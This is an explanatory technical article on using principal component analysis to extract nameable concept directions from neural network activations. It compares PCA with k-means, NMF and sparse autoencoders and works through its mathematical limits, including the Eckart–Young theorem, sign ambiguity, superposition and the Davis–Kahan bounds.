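# Principal component analysis as a baseline for extracting concepts from deep network features

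## What is concept extraction, and where does PCA come in?

Concept extraction is the search for patterns inside a trained neural network that a person can recognise and name. A network that sorts photographs into categories turns each photograph into long lists of numbers, and those numbers may contain a pattern that appears whenever the photograph shows a dog's ear. Concept extraction looks for such patterns without needing anyone to label the ears first. The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique from the early twentieth century that finds the directions along which data points spread out most. Newer methods usually need more computation, and researchers often judge them by how much they improve on PCA.

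### Activations

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in numbers from the layer before it and outputs a new list. An activation is the list that a chosen layer outputs for one input, and each number in it is the output of one neuron. The input can be a whole image, a patch of an image or a token (a word or a piece of a word). If the layer has p neurons, each activation is a point in a p-dimensional space called the activation space.

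For example, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues cut photographs of police vans into segments, such as a tyre, a logo or a stretch of asphalt. They enlarged each segment to the size of a normal photograph, fed it to the image classifier Inception-V3, and took one activation per segment from a late layer. Distance in such a layer tracks visual similarity fairly well, so the activations for two tyres from different vans tend to be close to each other and far from those for asphalt.

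The text example dates from 1991, when Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who mary chases feed cats". A recurrent network carries its internal state forward from word to word, so its activation after each word depends on that word and the ones before it. The main hidden layer of Elman's network had 70 neurons, so each activation there consisted of 70 numbers.

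We can split the network at the chosen layer into h, which maps the input to that layer's activations, and g, which maps those activations to the output. For an input x, the activation is a = h(x) and the network's output is g(h(x)). A researcher can then alter an activation or replace it with an approximation, run g on the result and see whether the prediction changes.

### Why directions and not neurons

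Many neurons in image networks respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A high value on a polysemantic neuron doesn't show which of those things was in the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real image networks come close to this, but neurons like these seem to be rare in large language models.

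In some layers, there is no reason to expect concepts to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues argue this for word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent its vocabulary. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights applied to the embeddings by the inverse of M, the model behaves exactly as before, although the value on every axis may have changed. Layers that apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately break this symmetry, which makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elman likewise expected the dimensions that mattered for the task not to line up with his network's 70 hidden units, which is why he turned to PCA.

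So researchers look for directions in activation space. A direction is a vector that specifies a particular mixture of neurons, and an activation can have a large or small component along it. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed step from male to female. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this example, networks represent concepts as directions, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present.

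Researchers still dispute how much of this is true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. It lists several findings against the strong form, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether a concept appears as a direction can also depend on how researchers define it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers that read the activations told white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers used "my stone" and "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99% at one middle layer.

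A space of p dimensions holds at most p mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues produced this in a toy network that had to represent five features (their word for concepts) in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. At 80% sparsity, with each feature usually absent, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, and it works only because the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues caution that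 it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. If superposition is common in real networks, PCA is inherently limited because it returns at most p directions, all perpendicular.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "concept". For the methods compared here, a concept is a pattern in activations that a person can recognise and name, such as "dog's ear" or "past tense". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information, and allows for concepts that a network uses but people have no words for. Ghorbani and colleagues don't define the term, but list three criteria for a good concept: different people should attach a similar meaning to its examples, the examples should look like one another and unlike those of other concepts, and the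 concept should matter for the network's prediction.

A concept direction is a vector taken to represent one concept. Researchers also call it a concept activation vector, after a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2018. In that method, a person chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects examples of it along with random counterexamples. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. This works only for concepts that someone thought to look for. Concept extraction instead produces the directions first, and people then look at the inputs that score highest on each one and try to name it.

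### One problem, four constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods are variants of one problem, which mathematicians know as dictionary learning. Run n inputs through h and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and p columns. Choose a number of concepts, k. Then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

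A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are the concept directions, which together form the dictionary. Each row of U is the code for one input, the k coefficients used to reconstruct its activation. For a single activation a, the formula is a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ. If v₁ stands for a dog's ear and v₂ for grass, then the code (3, 1, 0, …, 0) means that the ear is strongly present, grass is present less strongly, and the other concepts are absent. The usual goal is to minimize the sum of the squared differences between A and UVᵀ.

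That target alone does not settle which directions come out. Multiply V by an invertible k × k matrix, adjust U to compensate, and the product stays the same while every direction in the dictionary changes. The methods therefore add constraints:

- k-means clustering: each code has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every activation gets exactly one dictionary vector, the centre of its cluster.
- PCA: the directions have unit length and are orthogonal to one another (VᵀV = I), and the coefficients can take any value, positive or negative.
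- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF): neither U nor V has a negative entry.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE): a small neural network ψ computes the codes from the activations, U = ψ(A), and each code has at most K non-zero entries.

In practice, PCA also subtracts the average activation at the start and adds it back at the end. A separate group, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, uses the same formulation with the same four constraints in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), so it is now somewhat standard. Fel and colleagues treat extraction as the first half of a concept-based explanation. The second half is scoring how much each concept contributes to the network's output.

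### Reconstruction, the data manifold and the convex hull

Think of a paint shop that matches a customer's colour from a fixed set of tins. The tins are the dictionary and the recipe is the code. The mixed paint is the reconstruction, the approximate activation that one gets by adding up the dictionary vectors in the amounts the code gives. Its distance from the original activation is the reconstruction error. (PCA allows negative amounts, which no paint shop can manage.)

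One might want more than a small error. Activations of real inputs are spread unevenly through activation space. For instance, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that cats form a region of their own because they tend to score high on directions such as furriness and pointed ears. The part of the space that real inputs occupy is called the data manifold, and it is usually thin and often curved or in several pieces. If the manifold were a horseshoe of wire hanging in an empty room, every real activation would sit somewhere on the wire. A point in mid-air would be off-manifold, meaning that the network does not produce it for any real input. The behavior of g at such a point may be a poor guide to its behavior on real inputs.

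The convex hull is a looser boundary around the same data. It consists of all weighted averages of the data points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the points were pins in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. With pins at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) lies inside the hull because it is half of the first pin plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) lies outside. A point inside the hull can still be off-manifold. For example, the hull of the horseshoe includes the empty gap between its arms.

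### A short history

Elman's study is an early example of using PCA to interpret a neural network. He recorded the network's 70 activation values after every word, ran PCA on them and plotted how the activation moved along selected components during a sentence. The second component marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the two paths stayed apart through the whole relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the information was no longer needed. Other components showed whether a verb takes an object and how deeply one clause was embedded in another. Elman also noted a weakness that still matters, which is that PCA is linear, while later parts of a network may combine its components in non-linear ways.

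The modern line of work began with images. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE, which groups the activations of image segments with k-means and treats each cluster as a concept. They applied it to 100 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that 50 pictures per category were enough. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo were among the most important concepts. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball.

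Clustering, however, records only whether a segment belongs to a concept, and ACE discards segments that fit no cluster, so one cannot turn its explanation back into a prediction to check what was lost. For this reason, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced clustering with matrix factorisation in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their framework, ICE, presented at AAAI in 2021, rebuilds the activations from the concepts, feeds them to the rest of the network and measures how far the predictions shift. CRAFT, which also uses NMF, followed in 2023. According to Fel and colleagues, ICE factorises activations that still carry a position in the image, whereas CRAFT works after the network has averaged over positions.

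Sparse autoencoders became the main method for extracting concepts from language models. They build on decades of research into sparse coding, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters. Lee and colleagues describe an early result, a direction for words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M, and a famous later one, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening the bridge direction made the model write more about the bridge.

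### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simple method that researchers run on the same data as a new method to check whether the new one is worth the extra work. PCA suits this role because it has one main setting, k, and no other dictionary of size k reconstructs the centred data with a smaller squared error. An SAE has to be trained, and researchers must also choose the size of its dictionary and how sparse its codes should be. If its directions are no easier to name than PCA's and no more useful for explaining the network, the extra work has brought little benefit.

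The choice of measure matters a good deal. Zhang and colleagues proposed NMF and used k-means and PCA as baselines, but PCA reproduced the original network's predictions most faithfully. The case for NMF therefore rested on whether people could understand its concepts, which the researchers tested separately with human participants.

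## How are concept directions built with PCA?

PCA finds directions with a single matrix decomposition, which takes seconds for a few thousand activations. Before running it, a researcher has to choose which activations go into the matrix. Afterward, they have to work out what each direction represents and whether the network uses it. Published methods use the same decomposition but differ considerably in how they handle these other steps.

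### Collecting the activations

The first step is to choose a layer. Early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges and textures and later ones to objects and their parts, so researchers who want nameable concepts usually take a late layer. Zhang and colleagues used the last feature map of an image classifier for the further reason that only an averaging step and one linear layer come after it. The rest of the network, g, is then linear, so a step along a concept direction changes the output by the same amount for every image. Other researchers judge layers subjectively. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, picked deep layers in five image classifiers after looking at what each layer yielded.

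The choice of sample limits which concepts can appear, because PCA finds the directions along which the sample varies. If every picture shows a zebra, the directions might separate close-ups from herds, while anything that all the pictures share goes into the mean. If the pictures come from many classes, the leading directions tend to separate groups of classes. A researcher can also use contrasting pairs, such as the same sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to lie, so that one chosen concept accounts for much of the variation.

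The researcher must also decide what counts as one activation. A convolutional network outputs a feature map, which is a grid of positions with one number per channel at each position. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last feature map for a standard 224-pixel image has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels. The researcher can average over the grid to get one activation per image, but this discards the location of a concept. Keeping the 49 positions as separate activations preserves the location, so the researcher can draw a heat map of the concept. In a language model, researchers can keep the activation of every token or take one per text. They often take the last token's activation, because in most current models it is the only one that can reflect the whole text.

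### From activations to directions

Start from the matrix A, with one activation per row, and let μ be the mean of its n rows. Subtracting μ from every row gives the centred matrix B. The singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits B into three factors:

B = PΣQᵀ

The principal components are the columns of Q, which are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, and the variance of the data along the i-th component is σᵢ²/(n − 1). The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, BᵀB/(n − 1), give the same directions. At most p components have non-zero variance, or n − 1 if that is smaller.

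Keep the first k columns of Q and call them V. This is the dictionary. The code for an activation a is its list of k scores:

u = Vᵀ(a − μ)

Each score uᵢ measures how far a lies from the mean along vᵢ. A score of zero therefore means that the activation is average in that respect, which is different from the concept being absent. The reconstruction adds the directions back to the mean in the amounts the scores give:

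â = μ + Vu = μ + VVᵀ(a − μ)

The projection matrix VVᵀ keeps the part of a − μ that lies along the k directions and drops the rest, so every reconstruction lies in the same flat space, the global subspace. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) rebuilt network activations from the top k components and measured how closely the result matched recordings of brain activity for different values of k.

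There is no agreed rule for choosing k. Some researchers keep enough components to cover a set share of the variance, such as 90%. Zhang and colleagues tried every multiple of 5 from 5 to 50. In *ConSim*, a study of text classifiers, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tried seven values from 3 to 500 and used separate validation samples to choose among them. Searching over k takes little compute with PCA because a larger k adds new directions and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out that with NMF, the whole dictionary changes whenever k does.

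### A fit by hand

In a layer with only two neurons, three inputs might produce the activations (0, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 0). None of these values is negative, as in any layer that ends with a ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero.

The mean is (2, 0.33). Subtracting it gives the three centred rows (−2, 0.67), (0, −0.33) and (2, −0.33). The next step is to compute BᵀB. Its diagonal entries are the sums of squares for the two neurons, 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and 0.44 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.67. The off-diagonal entry is the sum of the products, −1.33 + 0 − 0.67 = −2. So

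BᵀB = [8, −2; −2, 0.67]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The eigenvalues of this matrix are about 8.51 and 0.16. They add up to 8.67, the total squared distance of the three points from their mean, so the first component covers 8.51/8.67, or about 98% of the variance.

The first principal component has a direction of about (0.969, −0.247). The score of the first activation is 0.969 × (−2) + (−0.247) × 0.67, which is about −2.10. The other two scores are about 0.08 and 2.02. With k = 1, PCA replaces each pair of numbers with one number. A high score means the first neuron is more active than average and the second is somewhat less active.

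### What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

PCA's advantage in reconstruction rests on a theorem that Eckart and Young published in 1936. Let B be any matrix, and let Bₖ be the matrix we get by keeping the k largest singular values and setting the others to zero. Then, for every matrix C of rank at most k,

‖B − Bₖ‖² ≤ ‖B − C‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The error on the left is exactly the sum of the squared singular values that were left out, σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …. In the example above, with k = 1, this is 0.16. Mirsky later extended the result to a wider family of error measures, and Fel and colleagues cite the combined theorem as the reason to expect the best reconstruction from PCA.

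The theorem covers the other methods because any product UVᵀ with k dictionary vectors has rank at most k, whatever constraints the method puts on U and V. k-means and NMF usually work on the original activations instead of the centred ones, but this cannot make their squared error lower than PCA's. The k-dimensional flat space with the smallest total squared distance to the data passes through the mean and runs along the first k components. PCA does need to store one extra vector, the mean.

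The guarantee has four limits:

- It holds for the activations used in the fit. On new inputs, another dictionary may do better.
- It concerns squared error in activation space. A small error along a direction to which g is sensitive can change the prediction, while a large error elsewhere may change nothing.
- It compares dictionaries with the same number of vectors, k. A sparse autoencoder may have a dictionary of many thousands of vectors and use a different handful for each activation. Its reconstructions as a group are then not confined to k dimensions, so the theorem doesn't apply.
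- It picks out a subspace and not the individual directions within it, because rotating them changes no reconstruction. PCA settles on particular directions only because it takes them in order of variance, and if two singular values are equal, even that leaves the choice open.

The last limit matters most for concept extraction. A small reconstruction error is no evidence that any single component stands for a concept.

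### Centred PCA and uncentred SVD

A researcher can also skip the subtraction and decompose A itself. People often call this SVD and the centred version PCA, although PCA uses an SVD too, and some papers treat the names as interchangeable. The two matrices differ by a term that depends only on the mean:

AᵀA = BᵀB + nμμᵀ

If the mean lies far from the origin, the extra term is large and pulls the first direction towards the mean. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a paper about financial trading signals, explains that uncentred PCA finds the directions with the most energy relative to the origin, while centred PCA finds the directions with the most spread around the mean. It also states that the mean direction comes first in uncentred PCA exactly when variation along the mean is uncoupled from variation across it and the mean direction has more energy than any direction perpendicular to it.

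In the three-point example, AᵀA has 20 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first uncentred direction is therefore (1, 0), which is the first neuron, and the scores are 0, 2 and 4. This direction is about 9 degrees from the mean and 14 from the first principal component. The first uncentred direction is generally pulled towards the mean in ReLU layers. Their activations have no negative entries, so AᵀA has none either, and its leading eigenvector can be written without them. As a result, the first uncentred direction often looks like a typical activation, and contrasts between inputs appear from the second direction onwards.

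Poché and colleagues treat PCA and SVD as separate methods. Their PCA subtracts the mean before projecting and adds it back when reconstructing, while their SVD does neither. They use the PCA and TruncatedSVD implementations from the Python library scikit-learn.

### Reading a component from both ends

If v is a principal component, so is −v. Flipping the sign of v flips the sign of every score but doesn't change the reconstructions. In the example, (−0.969, 0.247) is an equally good answer, with scores of 2.10, −0.08 and −2.02. Software picks one of the two by a convention unrelated to meaning, so a researcher who looks only at the highest-scoring inputs sees one half of the component, and which half depends on the software.

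The remedy is to look at both ends. For each component, Poché and colleagues list the five words with the highest scores and, if the method allows negative scores, the five with the lowest. Mehta and Bonner divided the pictures in ImageNet into two halves at the median score of each component. Three components then give eight groups, depending on which side of each median a picture falls. (They used the groups as labels for training new networks.)

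When the positions in a feature map are kept separate, the scores also show where in an image a component is strong. Mikriukov and colleagues project the feature vector at each position of a new image onto the component, then enlarge the resulting grid of scores to the size of the image. Their formula for new images does not subtract the mean, which shifts every score by the same constant. The pattern stays the same, but a score of zero no longer corresponds to the average.

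Zhang and colleagues illustrate each concept with the images that score highest on it, and highlight the areas where the heat map exceeds half of its range. This suits NMF, whose scores are never negative. PCA scores can be negative, though, and this method doesn't show the images and areas that score lowest, which may have put PCA at a disadvantage when they asked people to interpret the concepts.

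Labelled examples of a concept can determine the sign of v. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents a software framework for steering language models, gives the usual rule of reversing v if the positive examples have a lower average score than the negative ones.

### Testing whether the network uses a component

The inputs with the highest and lowest scores on a component suggest a name for it, but they don't show that it affects the output. Testing that requires editing the reconstruction â and passing it through g. Deleting component i gives â − uᵢvᵢ, and the difference between g(â) and g(â − uᵢvᵢ) is the component's effect on the output for this input. Deletion sets the component's score to zero, which is its average, so the effect is measured relative to an average score on that component.

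If g is linear, g(a) = w · a + b, we can work out the effect without running the network:

g(â) = (w · μ + b) + u₁(w · v₁) + … + uₖ(w · vₖ)

The term in brackets is the same for all inputs. Each component then contributes its score times a fixed weight, w · vᵢ, and deleting the component changes the output by that product. Flipping a component's arbitrary sign reverses both uᵢ and vᵢ, so the product stays the same but the weight changes sign. Ranking the components from highest weight to lowest could therefore give a different order if the software chose different signs, which ranking by the weight's absolute value avoids.

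For a non-linear g, Zhang and colleagues shift the activation slightly forwards and backwards along vᵢ, measure the slope of the output, and average it over the sample. Poché and colleagues multiply each score by the gradient of the output with respect to that score. They work at the penultimate layer, where Fel and colleagues had proved that this product is an optimal measure of importance.

### Pipelines for images and text

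The choices above combine into quite different pipelines. Two pipelines in the table have not been discussed yet. The one in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues, 2023) works on image classifiers, and the one in *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) works mainly on language models.

| Pipeline | Sample | One row of the matrix | Directions kept | How the researchers rank or test them |
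|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE with PCA (Zhang and colleagues) | Images of one class | One position in the feature map | 5 to 50 | Slope of the class score along the direction |
| Graziani and colleagues | Images of all classes | One image, averaged over positions | The top few for each class | Gradient times activation, compared across classes |
| Poché and colleagues | Texts of all classes | One text | 3 to 500 | Gradient times score |
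| *Representation Engineering* | Usually 5 to 128 pairs of prompts | The difference between two activations | 1 | Accuracy in detecting the concept; effect of editing activations |

ICE accepts any method that can compress activations and approximately undo the compression. Zhang and colleagues fitted PCA separately for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and each of 200 bird species in a second dataset. To explain one picture, ICE scores each position for every component, averages the scores over the picture and multiplies each component's average by its weight w · vᵢ. With PCA, these products and the constant term add up to the class score of the reconstruction. For the study with human participants, the researchers fitted ten components per class and showed the five with the highest weights.

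Graziani and colleagues start with an SVD of the averaged activations and don't mention subtracting the mean. They describe the singular values as ranking directions by variance, but without centring, these values measure how far the activations spread from the origin rather than from their mean. This ranking matters little because they replace it with one that also uses gradients. For each image, they express both the activation and the gradient of the output in terms of the singular vectors and multiply the two, coefficient by coefficient. A direction then ranks high only if the images have large coefficients along it and the output also responds to it. For each class, they average these products and calculate how many standard deviations the average lies above that of all the other classes. The directions with the largest differences become the candidates for that class.

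Graziani and colleagues then refine each candidate direction by clustering. They take the images with the highest coefficients along the direction, group them by the similarity of their activations, and discard small groups, such as those with fewer than five images. The mean activation of each remaining group becomes a concept vector. For police vans, the top direction in Inception-V3 responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws, and clustering split it into one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur. They initially assumed that concept vectors should be perpendicular, but the group averages generally aren't. Because the final vectors are the centres of clusters that SVD helped to find, their quality can't be credited to SVD alone.

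Poché and colleagues fitted PCA to classifiers that sort biographies by profession, film reviews by opinion and tweets by emotion. They used one set of components for all the classes in a dataset, so the same concept could count for one class and against another. Some datasets were too small for the extraction methods to work well, so the researchers cut the texts at punctuation marks and added the pieces as extra samples. They wanted to measure whether the concepts help a second language model predict the classifier's answers.

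### Making the first component the wanted concept

In those pipelines, researchers extract directions and then interpret them, whereas in representation engineering they choose the concept first and design the data so that the concept is the main source of variation.

For a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues ask the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, end the prompt just where the model would state the amount, and record the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they use each statement twice, after instructions to pretend to be an honest person and then a dishonest one, and record the activations throughout the statement. They subtract one activation in each pair from the other, which removes much of what the two prompts share, such as topic and grammar. They then scale the differences to a standard size, run PCA on them and keep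 only the first component, which they call the reading vector. The dot product of this vector with a new activation is the score for the concept.

Centring can remove the concept direction when PCA is applied to differences between paired examples. Suppose four pairs give the honest-minus-dishonest differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). The consistent effect of honesty is (3, 0), and the rest is noise. But (3, 0) is also the mean, so PCA subtracts it and returns the noise direction, (0, 1). If we reverse the sign of every second difference, the list becomes (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The mean is now zero, so centring changes nothing, and the first component is (1, 0), which explains 90% of the variance.

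This is why Zou and colleagues alternate the signs of the differences for behaviours. For concepts, they pair the texts at random, so some differences run from less to more truthful and others from more to less. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random. *EasySteer* includes a variant that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its members. This leaves half the difference and its negative, so the mean is exactly zero. Midpoint subtraction gives the same directions as an uncentred SVD of the differences, and changing the signs gives nearly the same directions. Another variant in *EasySteer* applies PCA to the unchanged differences, which is safe only if the software doesn't subtract the mean.

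Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that if every pair of activations differs by exactly the same vector, the differences have no variance and PCA's first component is undefined. This is true of the formula they give for representation engineering, but that formula omits the step that flips the sign of some differences. With that step, the differences are the vector and its negative, and PCA recovers the direction. Im and Li also warn, correctly, that if one runs PCA on the activations instead of their differences, the first component follows whatever varies most. In their illustration, it is nearly perpendicular to the desired direction.

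A simpler alternative is to average the differences. The average also gives the size of the shift, whereas PCA returns only a direction of length one. However, averaging requires labels showing which member of each pair has more of the concept. If the pairs are randomly ordered, the average is close to zero, while PCA can still find the direction and needs labels only to choose its sign.

PCA can still find a direction for the wrong feature, because there are very few pairs compared with the thousands of dimensions in an activation. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs can perform much worse than average because the sampled texts also differ in some superficial feature, which the first component captures.

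## Does a direction of high variance correspond to a concept?

People who use PCA to extract concepts assume that the leading k components span a subspace containing most of the variation in the activations. They also assume that each component, taken alone, stands for something a person can recognise. The Eckart–Young theorem supports only the first assumption.

Psychologists encountered this difference long before anyone studied deep networks. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) illustrates it with students who sit an exam with many questions. PCA can roughly summarise each student's answers in two numbers. An analyst would like one axis to represent linguistic ability and the other logical ability, but every rotation of the axes summarises the answers equally well.

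### Variance and meaning

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to the activation whenever it is present, and it is present in a fraction f of the inputs, independently of everything else. It then adds this much variance along its direction:

s²f(1 − f)

A concept of strength s that is present in half of the inputs adds 0.25s² to the variance. A concept present in 1% of inputs adds about 0.01s², so it would have to be five times as strong to add the same variance. A concept present at the same strength in every input adds no variance.

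In an example from Fel and colleagues, every picture in the dog class shows a dog's head, so PCA may miss the head even if the classifier depends on it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) lists this among the limitations of both PCA and SVD. That seems too strong for uncentred SVD, because its first direction usually points roughly towards the mean and so includes the head, though mixed with everything else the pictures share.

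A researcher who looks only at the top principal components can also miss a concept that does vary. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that takes in a list of binary values and classifies it in two unrelated ways. One classification is easy because it can be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the other is highly non-linear. The network got both right on held-out data, and its final layer computed both from the same penultimate activations. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in those activations and the hard one only about 5%. In the top principal components, the inputs formed clear clusters by the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible influence.

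These experiments come from an earlier paper with the same first author, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). Lampinen and colleagues explain that features a network learns first tend to take up more of the variance, and that simple features are usually learned first. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap also arises because a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways, which spreads the variance over more directions. The researchers found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

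Variance is a poor measure of how much a network relies on a feature, because it depends partly on how common the feature is and when the network learned it. In language models, a few very large activations can dominate the first component. Variance is still relevant to what a network does. The 2024 paper also reports that these biases shift which features a model uses for a later classification task.

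### Perpendicular axes and related concepts

Principal components are always perpendicular, whereas the features inside a network often correlate or partly overlap, as Barez and colleagues point out. Take two concepts, say "wolf" and "husky", with directions 60 degrees apart: c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.5, 0.87). If their strengths vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the covariance matrix is

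c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ = [1.25, 0.43; 0.43, 0.75]

The first principal component lies halfway between the two concepts, 30 degrees from each, and has a variance of 1.5. The second is perpendicular to it and has a variance of 0.5. The first measures the total amount of wolf and husky, and the second measures which is stronger. Both are reasonable summaries of the data, but neither is one of the original concepts.

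Fel and colleagues suspect that perpendicular axes are a poor fit for a single class, because classifiers draw the activations of a class together in the last layer. They add that such axes could be useful when studying all classes at once.

Overlap also means that a single vector can't both encode a concept and measure its strength. Doumanoglou and colleagues distinguish a concept's encoding direction, the vector the network adds when the concept is present, from its decoding direction, the vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the concept's strength. If all the concepts are perpendicular, one vector can serve as both. In the example, the dot product with c₁ also picks up half of the husky's strength. To measure the wolf alone, we need a vector perpendicular to c₂, such as (1, −0.58). PCA has only one vector per component, which it uses both to compute the score and to rebuild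 the activation.

### Dense codes

A picture contains only a few of the concepts a network can represent, so we might expect most coefficients in its code to be zero. A PCA coefficient is zero only if the activation is exactly average along that component, which almost never happens. When Fel and colleagues applied PCA to three image classifiers, the share of zeros in the codes was 0.00 for all three.

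Every component therefore contributes to every reconstruction, and many of the contributions partly cancel. In the wolf and husky example, an activation that differs from the mean by c₁ alone has a score of 0.87 on the first component and 0.5 on the second (or −0.5, depending on the component's sign). The first component adds some husky, which the second removes. Someone looking only at the larger score would conclude that the picture contained a bit of both animals. Such cancellations are much harder to untangle with fifty components than with two.

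### Three concepts in two dimensions

When a layer stores concepts in superposition, there are more concepts than principal components, so some concepts can't have a component of their own.

The smallest example has three concepts in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), c₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the concepts are equally frequent and each input contains exactly one of them at strength 1. The three vectors add up to zero, so the mean is zero. The covariance matrix is

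(c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ + c₃c₃ᵀ)/3 = [0.5, 0; 0, 0.5]

This is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the variance is 0.5 along every direction in the plane. Any two perpendicular axes are valid principal components and reconstruct the data perfectly. But at most one of the three concepts can lie along an axis, since no two of them are perpendicular. If the first axis matches c₁, the three concepts score 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on it. Their scores on the other axis are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so that axis contrasts c₂ with c₃.

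In a real sample, the three counts will differ slightly, and these chance differences determine the axes. With 110 examples of c₁ and 95 of each of the others, the variance is about 0.52 along c₁ and 0.48 perpendicular to it, so the first component lies along c₁. If c₂ has the 110 examples instead, the first component turns by 60 degrees and lies along c₂. With 90 examples of c₁ and 105 of each of the others, the first component lies along the difference between c₂ and c₃, which matches none of the three concepts. Differences of this size are common in a random sample of 300.

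### Near-ties and the Davis–Kahan bound

This can also happen when two variances are only nearly equal. Suppose the first three components have true variances of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. If sampling error lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the first two components swap order. If it instead adds a covariance of 0.1 between them without changing their variances, both rotate by about 32 degrees. The plane they span stays the same in either case.

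In 1970, Davis and Kahan proved a general limit on such rotations. The limit grows in proportion to the error in the matrix and shrinks as the gap widens between the eigenvalues of interest and the rest. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes the error as noise and the gap as signal.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the gaps between the true variances. Let S be the true covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let Ŝ be the covariance matrix of the sample. If vⱼ and v̂ⱼ are their j-th eigenvectors and θⱼ is the angle between them, then

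sin θⱼ ≤ 2‖Ŝ − S‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

‖Ŝ − S‖ is the largest error in the variance along any direction. The denominator is the gap between the component's variance and that of the nearer neighbouring component. For the first component, this is the gap to the second.

The bound for the whole subspace spanned by the first k components has a different denominator:

√(sin² φ₁ + … + sin² φₖ) ≤ 2√k ‖Ŝ − S‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

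The angles φ₁ to φₖ measure how far the estimated subspace tilts away from the true one. Only the gap between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues matters, so equal eigenvalues among the first k components do not make the estimated subspace less accurate.

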